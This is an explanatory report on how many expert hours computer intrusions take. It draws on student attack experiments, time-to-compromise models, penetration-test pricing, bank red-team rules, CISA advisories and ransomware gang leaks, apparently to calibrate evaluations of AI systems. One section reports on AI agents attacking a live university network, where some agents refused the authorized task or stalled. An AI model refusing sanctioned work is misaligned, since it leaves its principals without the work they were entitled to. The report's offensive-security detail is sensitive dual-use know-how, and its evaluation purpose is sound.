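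Even with report forms, the researchers had trouble recording labor. Some students reported the time they spent planning, while others counted only time spent using the system. Students often worked on several attacks at once and found it hard to divide their hours among them. Some attacks ran unattended for long periods. The system logged more than 73,000 commands and programs from the attackers, but software launched most of them automatically, so the count is a poor measure of labor. Olovsson and colleagues found clear evidence that some students underestimated their working time, so the reported hours are probably too low.

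The students also counted breaches differently. Some who took over a workstation and then the server reported a single breach, and others reported two. If a student did both in six hours, the time per breach would be six hours by the first count and three by the second.

### Four hours per breach

A larger experiment followed, with the students working in pairs. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, analyzed 59 breaches by 12 pairs who attacked a university system. They propose that attackers go through three phases:

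- **Learning:** The attackers are still finding out about the system and rarely succeed. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *Security intrusion process*, put any breach at this point down to luck.
- **Standard attacks:** The attackers try methods that are already known, and they succeed much more often.
- **Innovative attacks:** The attackers have to come up with methods of their own, and success becomes less likely again.

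In the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which engineers also use for the failures of machine parts. If the mean time is μ, then:

**probability that a breach takes longer than t = e^(−t/μ)**

Breaches took a mean of about four hours. If the times followed an exponential distribution with that mean, 22% of breaches would take less than an hour and half would take less than 2 hours 46 minutes, but 14% would take more than eight hours and 5% more than twelve. A pair that had worked for four hours without success could also expect to need another four. This is plausible for people working through a list of known methods, if each method is about as likely to work as the last, but less plausible in the learning phase, when every hour should improve the attackers' chances.

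McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) point out in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* that the four hours could be the pair's combined time or the time each student spent, so one breach took either four or eight person-hours. Both figures are too low if these students left out some of their planning time, as the pilot students did.

The average also leaves out the learning phase. If a pair spent 20 hours learning about the system and then achieved five breaches at four-hour intervals, the mean time between breaches would be four hours. But the pair would have worked for 40 hours in total, or eight hours per breach. The four-hour figure is the better guide to how long the next breach will take, but an estimate of the work done so far has to include the learning phase.

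The research group also ran a version with a different target, a network of personal computers connected to a server. Gustafson, Jonsson and Olovsson's *On the modelling of preventive security* (1996) describes how undergraduates attacked the network and reported on their activities as they went. In all these experiments, students attacked 1990s university systems.

The Tularosa study, published in 2019, tested how deception affects professional attackers. More than 130 red-teamers attacked a test network over two days, while the researchers varied whether it contained decoys and whether the attackers had been told about them. Giving everyone the same amount of time makes it easier to compare how far they got, but the two days are not a measurement of how long a compromise takes.

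### A formula for time to compromise

McQueen and his colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory had to estimate how much a set of security improvements had reduced the risk to an industrial control system. To do this, they needed to know how long an attacker would take to compromise each component. In their model, that time depends on whether the attacker can use a known vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone gain control) and whether the attacker already has an exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of the flaw).

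| The attacker's situation | Average time in the model | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| She has an exploit that works on this component | 1 day | The student pairs' four hours, doubled |
| The component has known vulnerabilities, but she has no exploit ready | 5.8 days for each vulnerability she tries | The average time from a vulnerability's announcement to the release of exploit code |
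| There is no known vulnerability that she can use | 21 days for an expert, 193 days for a novice | Mostly the wait for someone to find a new vulnerability |

They chose one working day for the first case "somewhat arbitrarily". The security writer Fred Cohen had suggested that preparing a serious attack takes a few days, and eight hours was slightly closer to that than four.

The model gives the probability that the attacker has a suitable exploit ready as:

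**P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)**

Here *v* is the number of known vulnerabilities on the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is the total number of known vulnerabilities, 9,447 in the database they used. The model assumes that an expert has 450 exploits, so the chance that she has one for any particular vulnerability is 450 ÷ 9,447, or 4.8%. If the component has ten vulnerabilities, she will have an exploit for 0.48 of them on average. If the matches are random, the chance that she has no exploit for any of them is e^(−0.48), or 0.62, so P₁ is 0.38.

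In the other 62% of cases, the expert has to find or write an exploit. The model assumes that an expert always succeeds with the first vulnerability she tries, so this takes 5.8 days. The expected time is therefore:

**0.38 × 1 day + 0.62 × 5.8 days = 4.0 days**

A less skilled attacker has fewer exploits ready and may have to try several vulnerabilities before finding one she can use. If none of them works, she has to wait for a new one. The full formula weights the three times by their probabilities:

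**T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃**

The times t₁, t₂ and t₃ correspond to the three rows of the table, with t₂ multiplied by the expected number of tries. The probability that the attacker can't use any of the known vulnerabilities is *u*. For an expert, *u* is zero whenever the component has at least one known vulnerability, so the last term disappears.

The inputs that depend on skill are mostly guesses. A novice has 50 exploits because Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, offered 50 at the time that were trivial to use. The values for the other three levels (150, 250 and 450) were based on an assumption that the number grows exponentially with skill, but they don't fit that pattern. To decide which vulnerabilities each type of attacker could exploit, one team member looked at 20 and judged that a novice could manage three, a beginner six, an intermediate attacker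 11 and an expert all 20.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say the assumption that exploits are spread evenly over vulnerabilities is incorrect. Attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used software, so for such software P₁ is probably too low and the expected time too long.

### Four days of what?

McQueen and his colleagues define time to compromise as a measure of the attacker's effort, but two of their three inputs don't measure effort. The one-day figure is an estimate of labor, equal to eight person-hours. The 5.8 days are the calendar time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the release of an exploit. During those days several people may have worked on the exploit around the clock, or one person may have written it in an afternoon. The attacker may have done none of this work, since she can download the exploit.

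For the expert, 3.6 of the four days come from the calendar figure, so the labor estimate depends almost entirely on how one converts that figure into working hours.

| How much work the 5.8 days contain | Expected labor for the compromise |
|---|---|
| Two hours | 4 hours |
| One person working a 40-hour week | 24 hours |
| 5.8 eight-hour working days | 32 hours |
| 5.8 days around the clock, with the one day also counted as 24 hours | 96 hours |

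A reader who multiplied four days by 24 would get the figure in the last row, which is clearly wrong as an estimate of one person's labor. The other rows are all possible estimates, and they differ by a factor of about eight even though the attacker, the component and the formula are the same.

For components with no known vulnerabilities, the time is an even worse measure of labor. The model assumes that new vulnerabilities appear every 30.4 days on average and that the attacker starts halfway through an interval. An expert therefore waits 15.2 days for the next vulnerability and 5.8 days for an exploit, or 21 days in total. She could spend that time looking for a new vulnerability herself, which a later section discusses, or attacking someone else.

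In the control system that McQueen and his colleagues assessed, the improvements reduced the number of vulnerabilities on the weakest component from 19 to 11.

| Attacker's skill | 19 known vulnerabilities | 11 known vulnerabilities | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
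| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

Reducing the number of vulnerabilities from 19 to 11 delays the expert by less than a day. Removing the other 11 would add more than two weeks, but the expert would spend most of that time waiting. A defender may not care whether the attacker is working or waiting, since she has the extra two weeks to install updates either way. But using the 21 days as the human time for a task would overstate the labor considerably.

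The novice figures are also doubtful because the printed formulas don't reproduce them. For a novice, the formulas give about 34 days with 19 vulnerabilities and 51 days with 11, but the published figures are 55.5 and 79.1 days. The formulas closely reproduce the other three rows.

### What later models kept

The model became popular despite these problems. Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, call it one of the most successful security metrics in practice but also identify several mathematical and methodological shortcomings. Their revision replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale and uses standard scores for how serious a vulnerability is and how hard it is to exploit.

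*Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) describes two of the models in which other researchers changed different parts of the original. Leversage and Byres (2008) used the average number of vulnerabilities in a network zone instead of the number on one component. Nzoukou and colleagues (2013) estimated a time for each exploit and combined the times so that one step of an attack could depend on another. This addresses a weakness of the original, which treats every component separately. An attacker who has learned to exploit a flaw on one machine should need much less time to exploit the same flaw on another.

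Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt adapted the model to industrial control systems, replacing the original 9,447 known vulnerabilities with 2,740. They kept the one day for an attacker with a ready exploit, but lengthened it for vulnerabilities with lower scores. That one day derives from a figure for 12 pairs of students in the 1990s, which McQueen and his colleagues doubled somewhat arbitrarily. Twenty-five years later, it was still the basis for estimating how long attacks on power and water systems take. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt evaluated their model by comparing its estimates with earlier research results, which is a weaker test than timing new attacks, especially if the earlier results depend on the same few measurements.

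They also cite a white paper according to which only 8% of the vulnerabilities in industrial systems had a public exploit in 2020. This suggests another problem with the 5.8-day average, which can include only vulnerabilities for which someone released an exploit. In industrial systems, those may be a small minority. An attacker who has to write an exploit for one of the others could need much longer.

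The meaning of "time to compromise" has also shifted. McQueen and his colleagues wanted to measure the attacker's effort, whereas Zieger and colleagues describe the metric as the expected time that a system remains uncompromised, given the threats it faces. If a server runs for a year before anyone attacks it and is then compromised after four hours of work, its time to compromise is four hours by McQueen's definition and a year by Zieger's.

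### How long is the tail?

Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), the largest study of time to compromise, measures how long computers went before being compromised, not how much work attackers did. It covers 203,025 malware intrusions on 261,757 computers. Holm found that log-normal and Pareto distributions fitted the times better than an exponential distribution did. Both can have much longer tails, so extremely long times are more common than an exponential distribution with the same mean would predict.

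These times measure how long computers went without an infection, which depends on how often users open dangerous files, how well the company protects its machines, and how much malware is in circulation. Two years without an infection does not represent two years of attacker work, and when a computer does get infected, nobody may have spent even a minute targeting it specifically. Holm's results therefore don't contradict the exponential fit for the students, whose times were measured while they were actively attacking a system.

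Differences among attackers and among targets are still a reason to expect a long tail in labor. Suppose half of all compromises take an average of one hour and the other half an average of seven, with an exponential distribution in each half. The overall mean is four hours, the same as the students' mean.

| | All compromises alike | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 hours | 4 hours |
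| Median | 2.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Share that take more than 12 hours | 5% | 9% |
| Share that take more than 24 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The mixture has a shorter typical time but more than six times as many compromises that take over 24 hours. The Chalmers pairs were all students attacking the same system, so they probably differed less than real attackers and real targets do. In the pilot, even students chosen for their similar background took quite different amounts of time on the same method. One knew the method existed but had to look up how to use it, and took much longer than most of the others. With only 59 breaches, a rare group of very slow ones would also be easy to miss.

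Predicting which compromises will be slow has proved difficult. In an earlier study, Holm and his colleagues tested how well 18 models for estimating security predicted the times of 34 successful intrusions in an international cyber defense exercise. The models used standard vulnerability scores, which alone did not predict the times accurately. Models that used all of a system's vulnerabilities did better than those that used only the most serious one.

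The shape of the distribution also affects which average an evaluator should use. METR's task lengths are geometric means. For an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, the geometric mean is 2.2 hours, and for the mixture in the table it is 1.5. Either average can reasonably describe a typical compromise. But estimating the total labor for an attack with ten similar compromises requires the ordinary mean, because the slow ones account for much of the total. Ten compromises with a mean of four hours take about 40 hours, whereas multiplying the geometric mean by ten gives only 22. The total would be lower than 40 if what the attacker learned on one machine helped with the next.

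## How many expert-hours go into penetration tests and red-team exercises?

Companies that sell penetration tests charge by the person-day, so they have to estimate the labor before they start. Their quotes are among the few documents in which an expert states how much work an attack on a particular network should take. But the estimates include work that criminals don't do, such as writing a report for the client, and they cover a whole set of systems rather than one successful route through them.

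A penetration test is mainly a search for weaknesses, while a red-team exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack and how they respond, and it can take months.

### From a list of systems to person-days

The client and tester first agree on the job, a step called scoping. They start by counting the addresses in use on a network, the functions and types of user in a web application, and the sites if the test includes offices. The number of user types matters because a customer, an employee and an administrator should each see different things, and the tester has to check all three. The client and tester also agree on what the tester must leave alone.

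The testing company then uses its experience with similar jobs to convert the counts into person-days. The days don't rise in proportion to the count. A hundred identical laptops may take only slightly longer to test than ten, because the tester can examine a sample, while one unusual application can take a week.

The estimate also depends on what the tester receives at the start. If she gets only the company's name, she has to find its systems and break in from outside. With an ordinary employee's account, she can skip that work, and design documents help her decide where to look. Clients who pay by the day therefore have good reason to provide both.

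Finally, the company adds time for setting up, writing the report and sometimes checking the client's repairs. An invented quotation for a regional insurer might look like this:

| Item | Basis | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 addresses reachable from the internet | 30 a day | 2 |
| One web application with three kinds of user | One day for the application, one for each kind of user | 4 |
| Internal networks at two offices | Two days each | 4 |
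| Setting up and agreeing on rules | Fixed | 1 |
| Writing the report | Three days for ten days of testing | 3 |
| Checking the repairs | Fixed | 1 |
| Total | | 15 |

At eight hours a day, the insurer is buying 120 hours, but only the first three items, or ten days, are testing. If the testers also spend an hour of each testing day on notes and calls with the client, the attack work comes to:

**10 × (8 − 1) = 70 hours**

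Two testers can do the ten days of testing in one working week. The insurer might then call the job a one-week test, which readers could easily take to mean 40 hours of work, although 15 person-days is 120 hours.

Even the 70 hours include more work than a single intrusion would need. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw in the web application after nine hours and reaches the customer database twelve hours later, for a total of 21 hours. The testers spend the other 49 hours on other systems, which they have to check because the insurer paid for all of them to be tested. The 21 hours are closer to the length of this intrusion, but they are probably too low for a real attacker, who wouldn't know in advance that the flaw was in the web application and might start somewhere else.

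Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, according to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which cites another author for the figure. At 40 hours a week, that is 40 to 80 hours for each full-time tester, including any reporting done in those weeks.

### Ten professionals on a university network

The same study also records what professionals achieved in a known amount of time, which is reported less often than the typical length of a test. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, recruited ten security professionals to attack the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks were in normal use and had about 8,000 connected machines. Each professional received a student's account and a computer with standard testing tools, so nobody had to break in from outside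 or assemble a toolkit.

The organizers asked each person to work at least ten hours, and describe the test as up to ten hours of active work during four days of access. Ten hours is about 10% of those 96 hours, less than half the 24% for someone who works on one target for a full 40-hour week.

The figure is imprecise because the study measured active time by whether someone had typed within a three-minute window, which would miss a long stretch of reading. Some professionals started automated scans and came back for the results, while others explored by hand as their scans ran. The highest-scoring professional had also done significant reconnaissance before receiving the computer the organizers used to record the work. Measured active time varied widely and did not correlate with success.

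Each of the ten professionals started from a student's account and, within about ten hours, found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them control of a system or administrator access to it. They could choose the easiest of the network's thousands of machines, so an attacker who wants one particular database might need far longer.

Their 69 valid reports covered 49 different vulnerabilities, because some people found the same ones. If everyone worked exactly ten hours, they spent 1.4 hours per valid report, or two hours per different vulnerability. The Chalmers students needed about four hours per breach, but this doesn't show that the professionals were faster, because many of the professionals' reports describe weaknesses much less serious than a breach.

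The professionals were still reporting new vulnerabilities late in their allotted time. Most of them found the same two flaws, while only one or two people found most of the others. More hours would therefore very likely have turned up more vulnerabilities. Ten hours spread over 8,000 hosts is 4.5 seconds per host, so the professionals had to rely on automated scans for most of the searching and decide which results to investigate.

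Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on the same network, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, and another component checks their findings before submission. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted toward their scores.

The better version, which used a mixture of models, came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The version based on GPT-5 beat five professionals, and six of its 11 findings were valid. The best agent from other companies and researchers beat only two professionals. Some of these other agents finished early, one in under 20 minutes, and others refused the task or got stuck. All the models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

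ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring, which added points for technical difficulty to points for severity. One professional had 13 valid findings and the highest severity score but ranked below the better ARTEMIS configuration because those findings were technically simpler. Counting only valid findings would put ARTEMIS third. Ten hours of ARTEMIS running also isn't equivalent to ten hours of one person working, because ARTEMIS had an average of almost three subordinate agents working at once, and at times eight.

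Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities it had missed, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found each one at least once, so it may have mainly needed help knowing where to look. If the same is true of people, much of the labor in a test goes into searching for weaknesses rather than exploiting them. Four vulnerabilities are too few to establish this even for ARTEMIS.

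### What an hour costs

The study gives hourly costs of $18.21 and $59 for the two versions of ARTEMIS, against $60 for a professional. The $60 is an average US salary of $125,034 divided by 2,080 working hours. But each participant received a flat $2,000, or $200 an hour for ten hours' work.

| | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
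| ARTEMIS with mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at the salary rate | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the flat fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

The last column assumes that the agents' costs were spread evenly over their 16 hours, and it counts trivial and critical findings equally. The agents' costs cover only the fees for running the models, but a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. If one person earning $60 an hour had to watch the cheaper version, its cost would rise from $18 to $78 an hour.

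Dividing the price of a test by the testers' hourly salary overstates the labor, because the price also has to cover sales, insurance, equipment and days without a client. If the insurer paid $24,000, the $200 hourly fee implies 120 hours of work, or 15 person-days. The $60 salary rate would imply 400 hours, or 50 person-days.

### Twelve weeks at a bank

Large European banks, stock exchanges and insurers have to undergo much longer exercises under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on how financial firms handle technology failures and attacks. In these exercises, testers imitate attackers likely to target the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which closely follow the European Central Bank's guide to such tests, the *TIBER-EU framework* (2025).

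The firm defines the scope as a set of functions critical to itself or to the financial system, rather than a set of addresses. It must submit the scope within six months of the authority's notification. A separate intelligence provider then studies the firm and its likely attackers, which typically takes about four weeks. The firm selects at least three attack scenarios, and the testers write a plan for carrying them out.

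The active phase of a red-team test must last at least 12 weeks. *Testing phase red team testing*, a copy of an older TIBER-EU text, describes 10 to 12 weeks as reasonable. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with at least two years each. An internal team also needs a lead and two others.

An exercise's length and team size give only a rough idea of the labor involved, because team members don't have to work on it full time. The table shows how much the smallest permitted teams would work if every member were full time.

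| Work | People | Weeks | Hours at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | 2 | About 4 | 320 |
| Active testing | 3 | 12 | 1,440 |
| Red-team report | 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 480 |

If the two testers instead worked half time and the manager a quarter of the time, the active phase would take 600 hours. A larger team or a longer exercise could take far more than 1,440 hours. A count of the red team's own hours would leave out the intelligence provider's hours, but a comparison with a real attacker should include them, because the attacker would have to do that reconnaissance too.

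The 1,440 hours also cover at least three scenarios, which the testers may run one after another or at the same time. An equal split among three would give each 480 hours. Some work will serve more than one scenario, so a scenario run on its own might take more than 480 hours.

Testers who get stuck can receive what the rules call a leg-up, meaning information or access that lets them move on to the next stage. One permitted reason is a lack of time. Suppose three testers work full time for three weeks without getting in, and the bank then gives them an account so that they have enough time to test the later stages properly. They have spent 360 hours on entry. Getting in without help would have taken more than that, but the record doesn't show how much more.

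Some of the 12 weeks may not be covert. If an exercise can't otherwise continue, the testers may, as a last resort, work with the defenders for a limited time. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on this kind of cooperation confirms that this time counts toward the 12 weeks.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test plans calls for a schedule for each scenario, divided into getting in, moving through the systems and getting out. A collection of these schedules would show how experts expect to divide their time among the stages. It would not show how long each stage actually took, however, and banks have good reasons to keep the schedules confidential.

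### How long CISA's red teams took

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacks organizations with their agreement or under its legal authority over federal networks, and publishes accounts of some of these exercises. The accounts give the timing of several stages of the attack, which a price quote for a test can't do.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red-team assessment that lasted about three months at a critical infrastructure organization. The team first researched the organization and sent phishing emails to 13 people. One person opened the malicious files, but a security control blocked them. The team then got in through something an earlier security test had left on a server.

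Within a week of entry, the team had reached several servers. After about two weeks, it controlled a domain controller, a central machine that manages accounts and access for much of a network. At 40 hours a week, that is up to 80 hours per person, not counting the research or the failed emails. Mandiant's red teams take somewhat less time, five to seven days on average, to achieve their objectives, though those objectives may be easier or harder than controlling the domain.

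The team spent the rest of the three months partly reaching more sensitive systems and partly waiting. For several weeks it kept access to a group of administrators' computers and periodically checked whether anyone had connected them to another network, which took very little labor. After CISA reported the flaw it had used to get in, the defenders noticed much of the team's activity on some systems. They declared an incident a week later and spent several weeks shutting the team out, until it had a foothold on only four machines and had to spend time rebuilding its access. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would only watch, so that the exercise could continue.

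In a 2023 assessment of a large federal agency, CISA imitated a foreign state's hackers for about five months, then worked with the defenders for three more. The first five months would amount to about 870 hours for one person working full time. The team gained control of the agency's main Windows network, but only after an administrator with the right privileges signed in to a machine the team had compromised. It then reached another organization through the agency's network.

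The team achieved its initial objectives before the five months were over. It then switched to a wider range of tools, some of them typical of less skilled attackers, to get the defenders' attention. Counting this extra activity would overstate how much work the objectives required. After five months, the security staff still didn't appear to be investigating, so the team told them. System administrators elsewhere in the agency had spent weeks looking into odd behavior on the network, but the security staff didn't know.

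Defenders can start responding much faster. In August 2026 CISA published an advisory on two simultaneous assessments in which its team used similar methods. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, quotes CISA's finding that the team gained full control of both organizations' domains. The first, a government services organization, never noticed the intrusion. The second, a water utility, isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

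The utility's quick response led the red team to switch to an assumed-breach approach, in which testers start as if they had already got in, according to *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026). A criminal who had been thrown out would have had to find a new way in or give up. The team's later success therefore shows what an intruder could do from inside, but the hours behind it don't include the time a second entry would have taken.

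### Would a criminal need more hours or fewer?

Testers have several advantages that reduce their hours. They have permission, so they don't need to conceal their identities or set up anonymous servers and payments. They often begin with an account. In the university study, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Covert red teams do have to hide from the defenders, but they don't risk prison if they are caught.

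Other conditions increase testers' hours. Testers must avoid damaging systems, document what they find and, under the DORA rules, report at least weekly and remove their tools afterward. An ordinary penetration tester keeps looking for weaknesses after finding one that would be enough for a criminal. Testers also have to attack the client, even if another company would be much easier to break into.

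Being able to choose a victim may be worth more than all the rest. Suppose that one company in ten takes ten hours to break into and search, while the other nine each take 100. A tester with a randomly assigned client needs on average:

**0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 hours**

A criminal who can tell after two hours whether a company is easy to break into will examine ten on average to find one that is. The search takes 20 hours and the intrusion another ten, for a total of 30. An investigator at the victim could find traces of at most 12 of those hours, because the criminal spent the other 18 on the nine rejected companies.

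Each of the three figures is useful for a different question. The 91 hours are the labor needed to attack a given company, the 30 are the labor behind a successful crime, and the 12 describe what happened to the victim. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system could break into a particular bank needs the first kind of figure, and tests are the better guide to it. Test data would badly mislead someone estimating how many companies a criminal group could attack in a year.

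The criminal's advantage depends on recognizing easy victims quickly. If checking each potential victim took nine hours, checking ten would take 90 hours, and choosing would save no time. Like a tester, a spy who wants one ministry's files can't choose an easier target, but the spy also lacks the tester's account, permission and leg-ups.

### When the budget runs out

A test normally ends when the time is up, whether or not the testers have finished. In an advisory on another critical infrastructure organization, CISA (2023) reports that its red team had a viable plan to compromise a sensitive business system but couldn't complete it within the assessment period. The defenders hadn't noticed anything, so a real attacker could have carried on. The hours spent on that system are therefore a lower limit on the hours needed to compromise it. At the federal agency, where the team reached its initial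 objectives early, the length of the exercise is an upper limit on the time those objectives took.

Mixing these cases produces misleading averages. Suppose three teams each have 80 hours to reach a database. One needs 20 hours, one needs 70, and one is still trying when the time runs out. The average budget is 80 hours, which says nothing about difficulty because the clients fixed it beforehand. The average of the two successes is 45 hours, which is too low because it ignores the hardest case. Counting the third team's 80 hours gives:

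**(20 + 70 + 80) ÷ 3 = 57 hours**

The true average must be higher than that, but these records can't show by how much. It would be 63 hours if the third team would have needed another 20 hours, and 223 if it would have needed another 500.

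## How many people work on an intrusion, and how is the work divided?

One or two testers can carry out an ordinary penetration test from the first scan to the final report. In a ransomware attack, the people working inside the victim's network may rely on dozens of others who never access it. Leaked chats from two criminal groups show how their members divide the work, and one group's chats also allow a rough estimate of the hours spent on each victim. Outsiders mostly have to guess how many people work on state operations and how they divide the work.

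### Who does what in a ransomware attack

Many ransomware groups operate as a service. A core group writes the malware, maintains the servers and runs the website where it threatens to publish stolen data. Other criminals, called affiliates, use the malware to attack companies and keep most of the ransom. The table uses the roles from *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of the ransomware group Conti. The last column is inferred from the nature of the work.

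| Work | Who does it | How many victims it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, paying and supervising people | The core group's managers | All of them |
| Writing and testing malware, running servers | Salaried programmers, testers and administrators | All of them |
| Getting into networks | The group's own staff, or brokers who sell access | One at a time or many at once, with many failures |
| Taking over the network and stealing data | Affiliates or salaried hackers | Usually one at a time |
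| Negotiating the ransom | Affiliates or specialist negotiators | One, after the attack |

A spy agency presumably needs people to choose targets and to translate and read what it steals, though it has no ransom to negotiate. It may also employ people who recruit informants or enter buildings.

Sometimes separate groups do different parts of the work. Mandiant saw one group pass access to another in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. That is probably a low estimate of how often attackers divide the work, because it would miss a gang whose own access team passes a network to its own hackers. Ransomware crews rely on other groups more than most attackers do. Another group's break-in started 30% of ransomware cases, double the share in 2024. Mandiant's figure for intrusions of all kinds is 10%.

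### Conti's payroll

Conti, which attacked the HSE in 2021, was one of the largest ransomware groups at the time. A Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats in February 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The main set of chats has 463 user names, but some people used several names, and some users were probably affiliates.

The payroll is a better guide to the group's size. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Mango, a mid-level manager, counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. A later article by Krebs on Security (2022) gives a range of 65 to more than 100, and Fokker and Tologonov (2022) put the payroll at 100 people.

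Gray and colleagues reproduce one of Mango's budgets, which lists 81 people with monthly salaries totaling $146,294, or about $1,800 per person. The main team had 52 people. Another 16 took software apart to see how it worked, six did research, four gathered information from public sources, and three belonged to a new team. Gray and colleagues think the list covers only one part of Conti, mainly development and infrastructure. The teams that broke into networks used a separate chat server, for which the paper gives 54 user names in one place and 248 in another. Adding the smaller number to Mango's 81 gives 135 people, assuming each user name belonged to a different person who was not on Mango's list.

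Conti's official hours were 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. Moscow time, five days a week, according to Fokker and Tologonov. Krebs on Security reports that the group staggered work weeks so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or answer victims. Staff had vacations and sick days, but many complained of working for days without sleep and of managers who ignored their requests for time off. Turnover was high, so some of the paid hours must have gone to training people who soon left.

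Payments are a poor way to estimate headcount. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that Conti's members had given for their salaries. At $1,800 a month, that would pay about 600 people for the 20 months of the chats, several times more than any count of employees. Senior members earned far more than the average, and some of the addresses may have received money from other sources.

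### About 320 hours per victim

With a headcount and a number of victims, we can estimate the average labor from the top down:

**hours per victim = staff × hours per person per year ÷ victims per year**

The number of victims is the weakest input. Gray and colleagues cite a report that Conti attacked "thousands of organizations". A Cybernews headline gives a figure of 1,000, but no counting method. Conti emerged around March 2020, so 1,000 attacks would mean about 500 victims a year over two years, or 400 a year over two and a half. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 in two years, Conti had at least 1,000 victims a year.

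| Input | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 65 | 87 | 135 |
| Hours per person per year | 1,600 (40 weeks of 40 hours) | 1,840 (46 weeks of 40 hours) | 2,400 (48 weeks of 50 hours) |
| Victims per year | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Hours per victim | 104 | 320 | 810 |

The high estimate is about eight times the low one. The true average would be at either end only if all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, so it is probably closer to the middle, assuming the inputs measure what they are supposed to measure.

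The 320 hours are much more than the 40 to 80 hours of a typical one-person penetration test, but they include work that a tester's hours leave out. Conti's staff spent time trying to get into companies and failing. They also lost infected machines they could have used, in one case probably because someone forgot to pay for a domain name. One employee's job was to keep Conti's malware from triggering antivirus software. He told a new hire that they had to retest the malware about every four hours, whenever Microsoft updated its antivirus program. This work supported the attacks on every victim, as did hiring and payroll. A penetration tester also uses tools that other people spent years writing, but the tester's hours don't include that work.

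Dividing the estimate by team shows how little of it may be specific to one victim. The four people who gathered public information would account for 15 hours per victim:

**4 × 1,840 ÷ 500 = 15 hours**

The same calculation gives 59 hours for the 16 people who reverse-engineered software, although they may not have looked at anything belonging to a particular victim. It gives about 200 hours for the 54 user names on the access teams' server. This is the closest estimate available from the chats of the labor needed to break into and take over a network, but it includes failed attempts, and some of those people may have had other jobs.

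The estimate also leaves out people who were not on the payroll. Conti hired outside spammers and used Emotet, a criminal service for infecting machines. Krebs on Security reported that Emotet had more than 50 programmers of its own. Affiliates are probably the largest omission. Gray and colleagues found that money sent to 17 of 32 known Conti ransom addresses was immediately split between two wallets, probably the core group's and an affiliate's. The core group most often kept 20%. The split probably reflects skill and risk as well as work, so it doesn't show how much of the work affiliates did. But if affiliates carried out half of the attacks and spent 150 hours on each, the average would rise from 320 to 395 hours.

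Victims missing from the count, by contrast, make the estimated average too high. A company that pays quickly may never appear on a group's website or tell anyone about the attack. If Conti had twice as many victims as in the middle estimate, the average would fall from 320 hours per victim to 160.

Conti's staff may have spent a day on a small firm and two months on a large one, so even an accurate average would describe few individual cases. We can't use the 320-hour average to estimate the labor behind the HSE attack, for example, because the HSE was much larger than most victims.

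### Two offices at Black Basta

Former members of Conti founded Black Basta in 2022. Someone leaked its chats in February 2025, and Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* describes a group with at least two offices, probably in or near Moscow. Its leader supervised the employees there so closely that they often asked his permission to leave their computers for a few minutes. More independent affiliates worked online with teams of their own. Other members specialized in programming, hiding malware from antivirus software, cracking passwords, or phoning victims' employees and pretending to be IT support.

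The employees' working days may have been longer than Conti's. Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Black Basta*, conclude from the chats that members ate and slept at the office. But people who share an office can talk without typing, so message times may miss much of their work. The chat nearly stopped in January and June 2024, which Flare interprets as organized vacations. Flare also notes that messages may be missing, since several core members went silent in June without any sign of a dispute.

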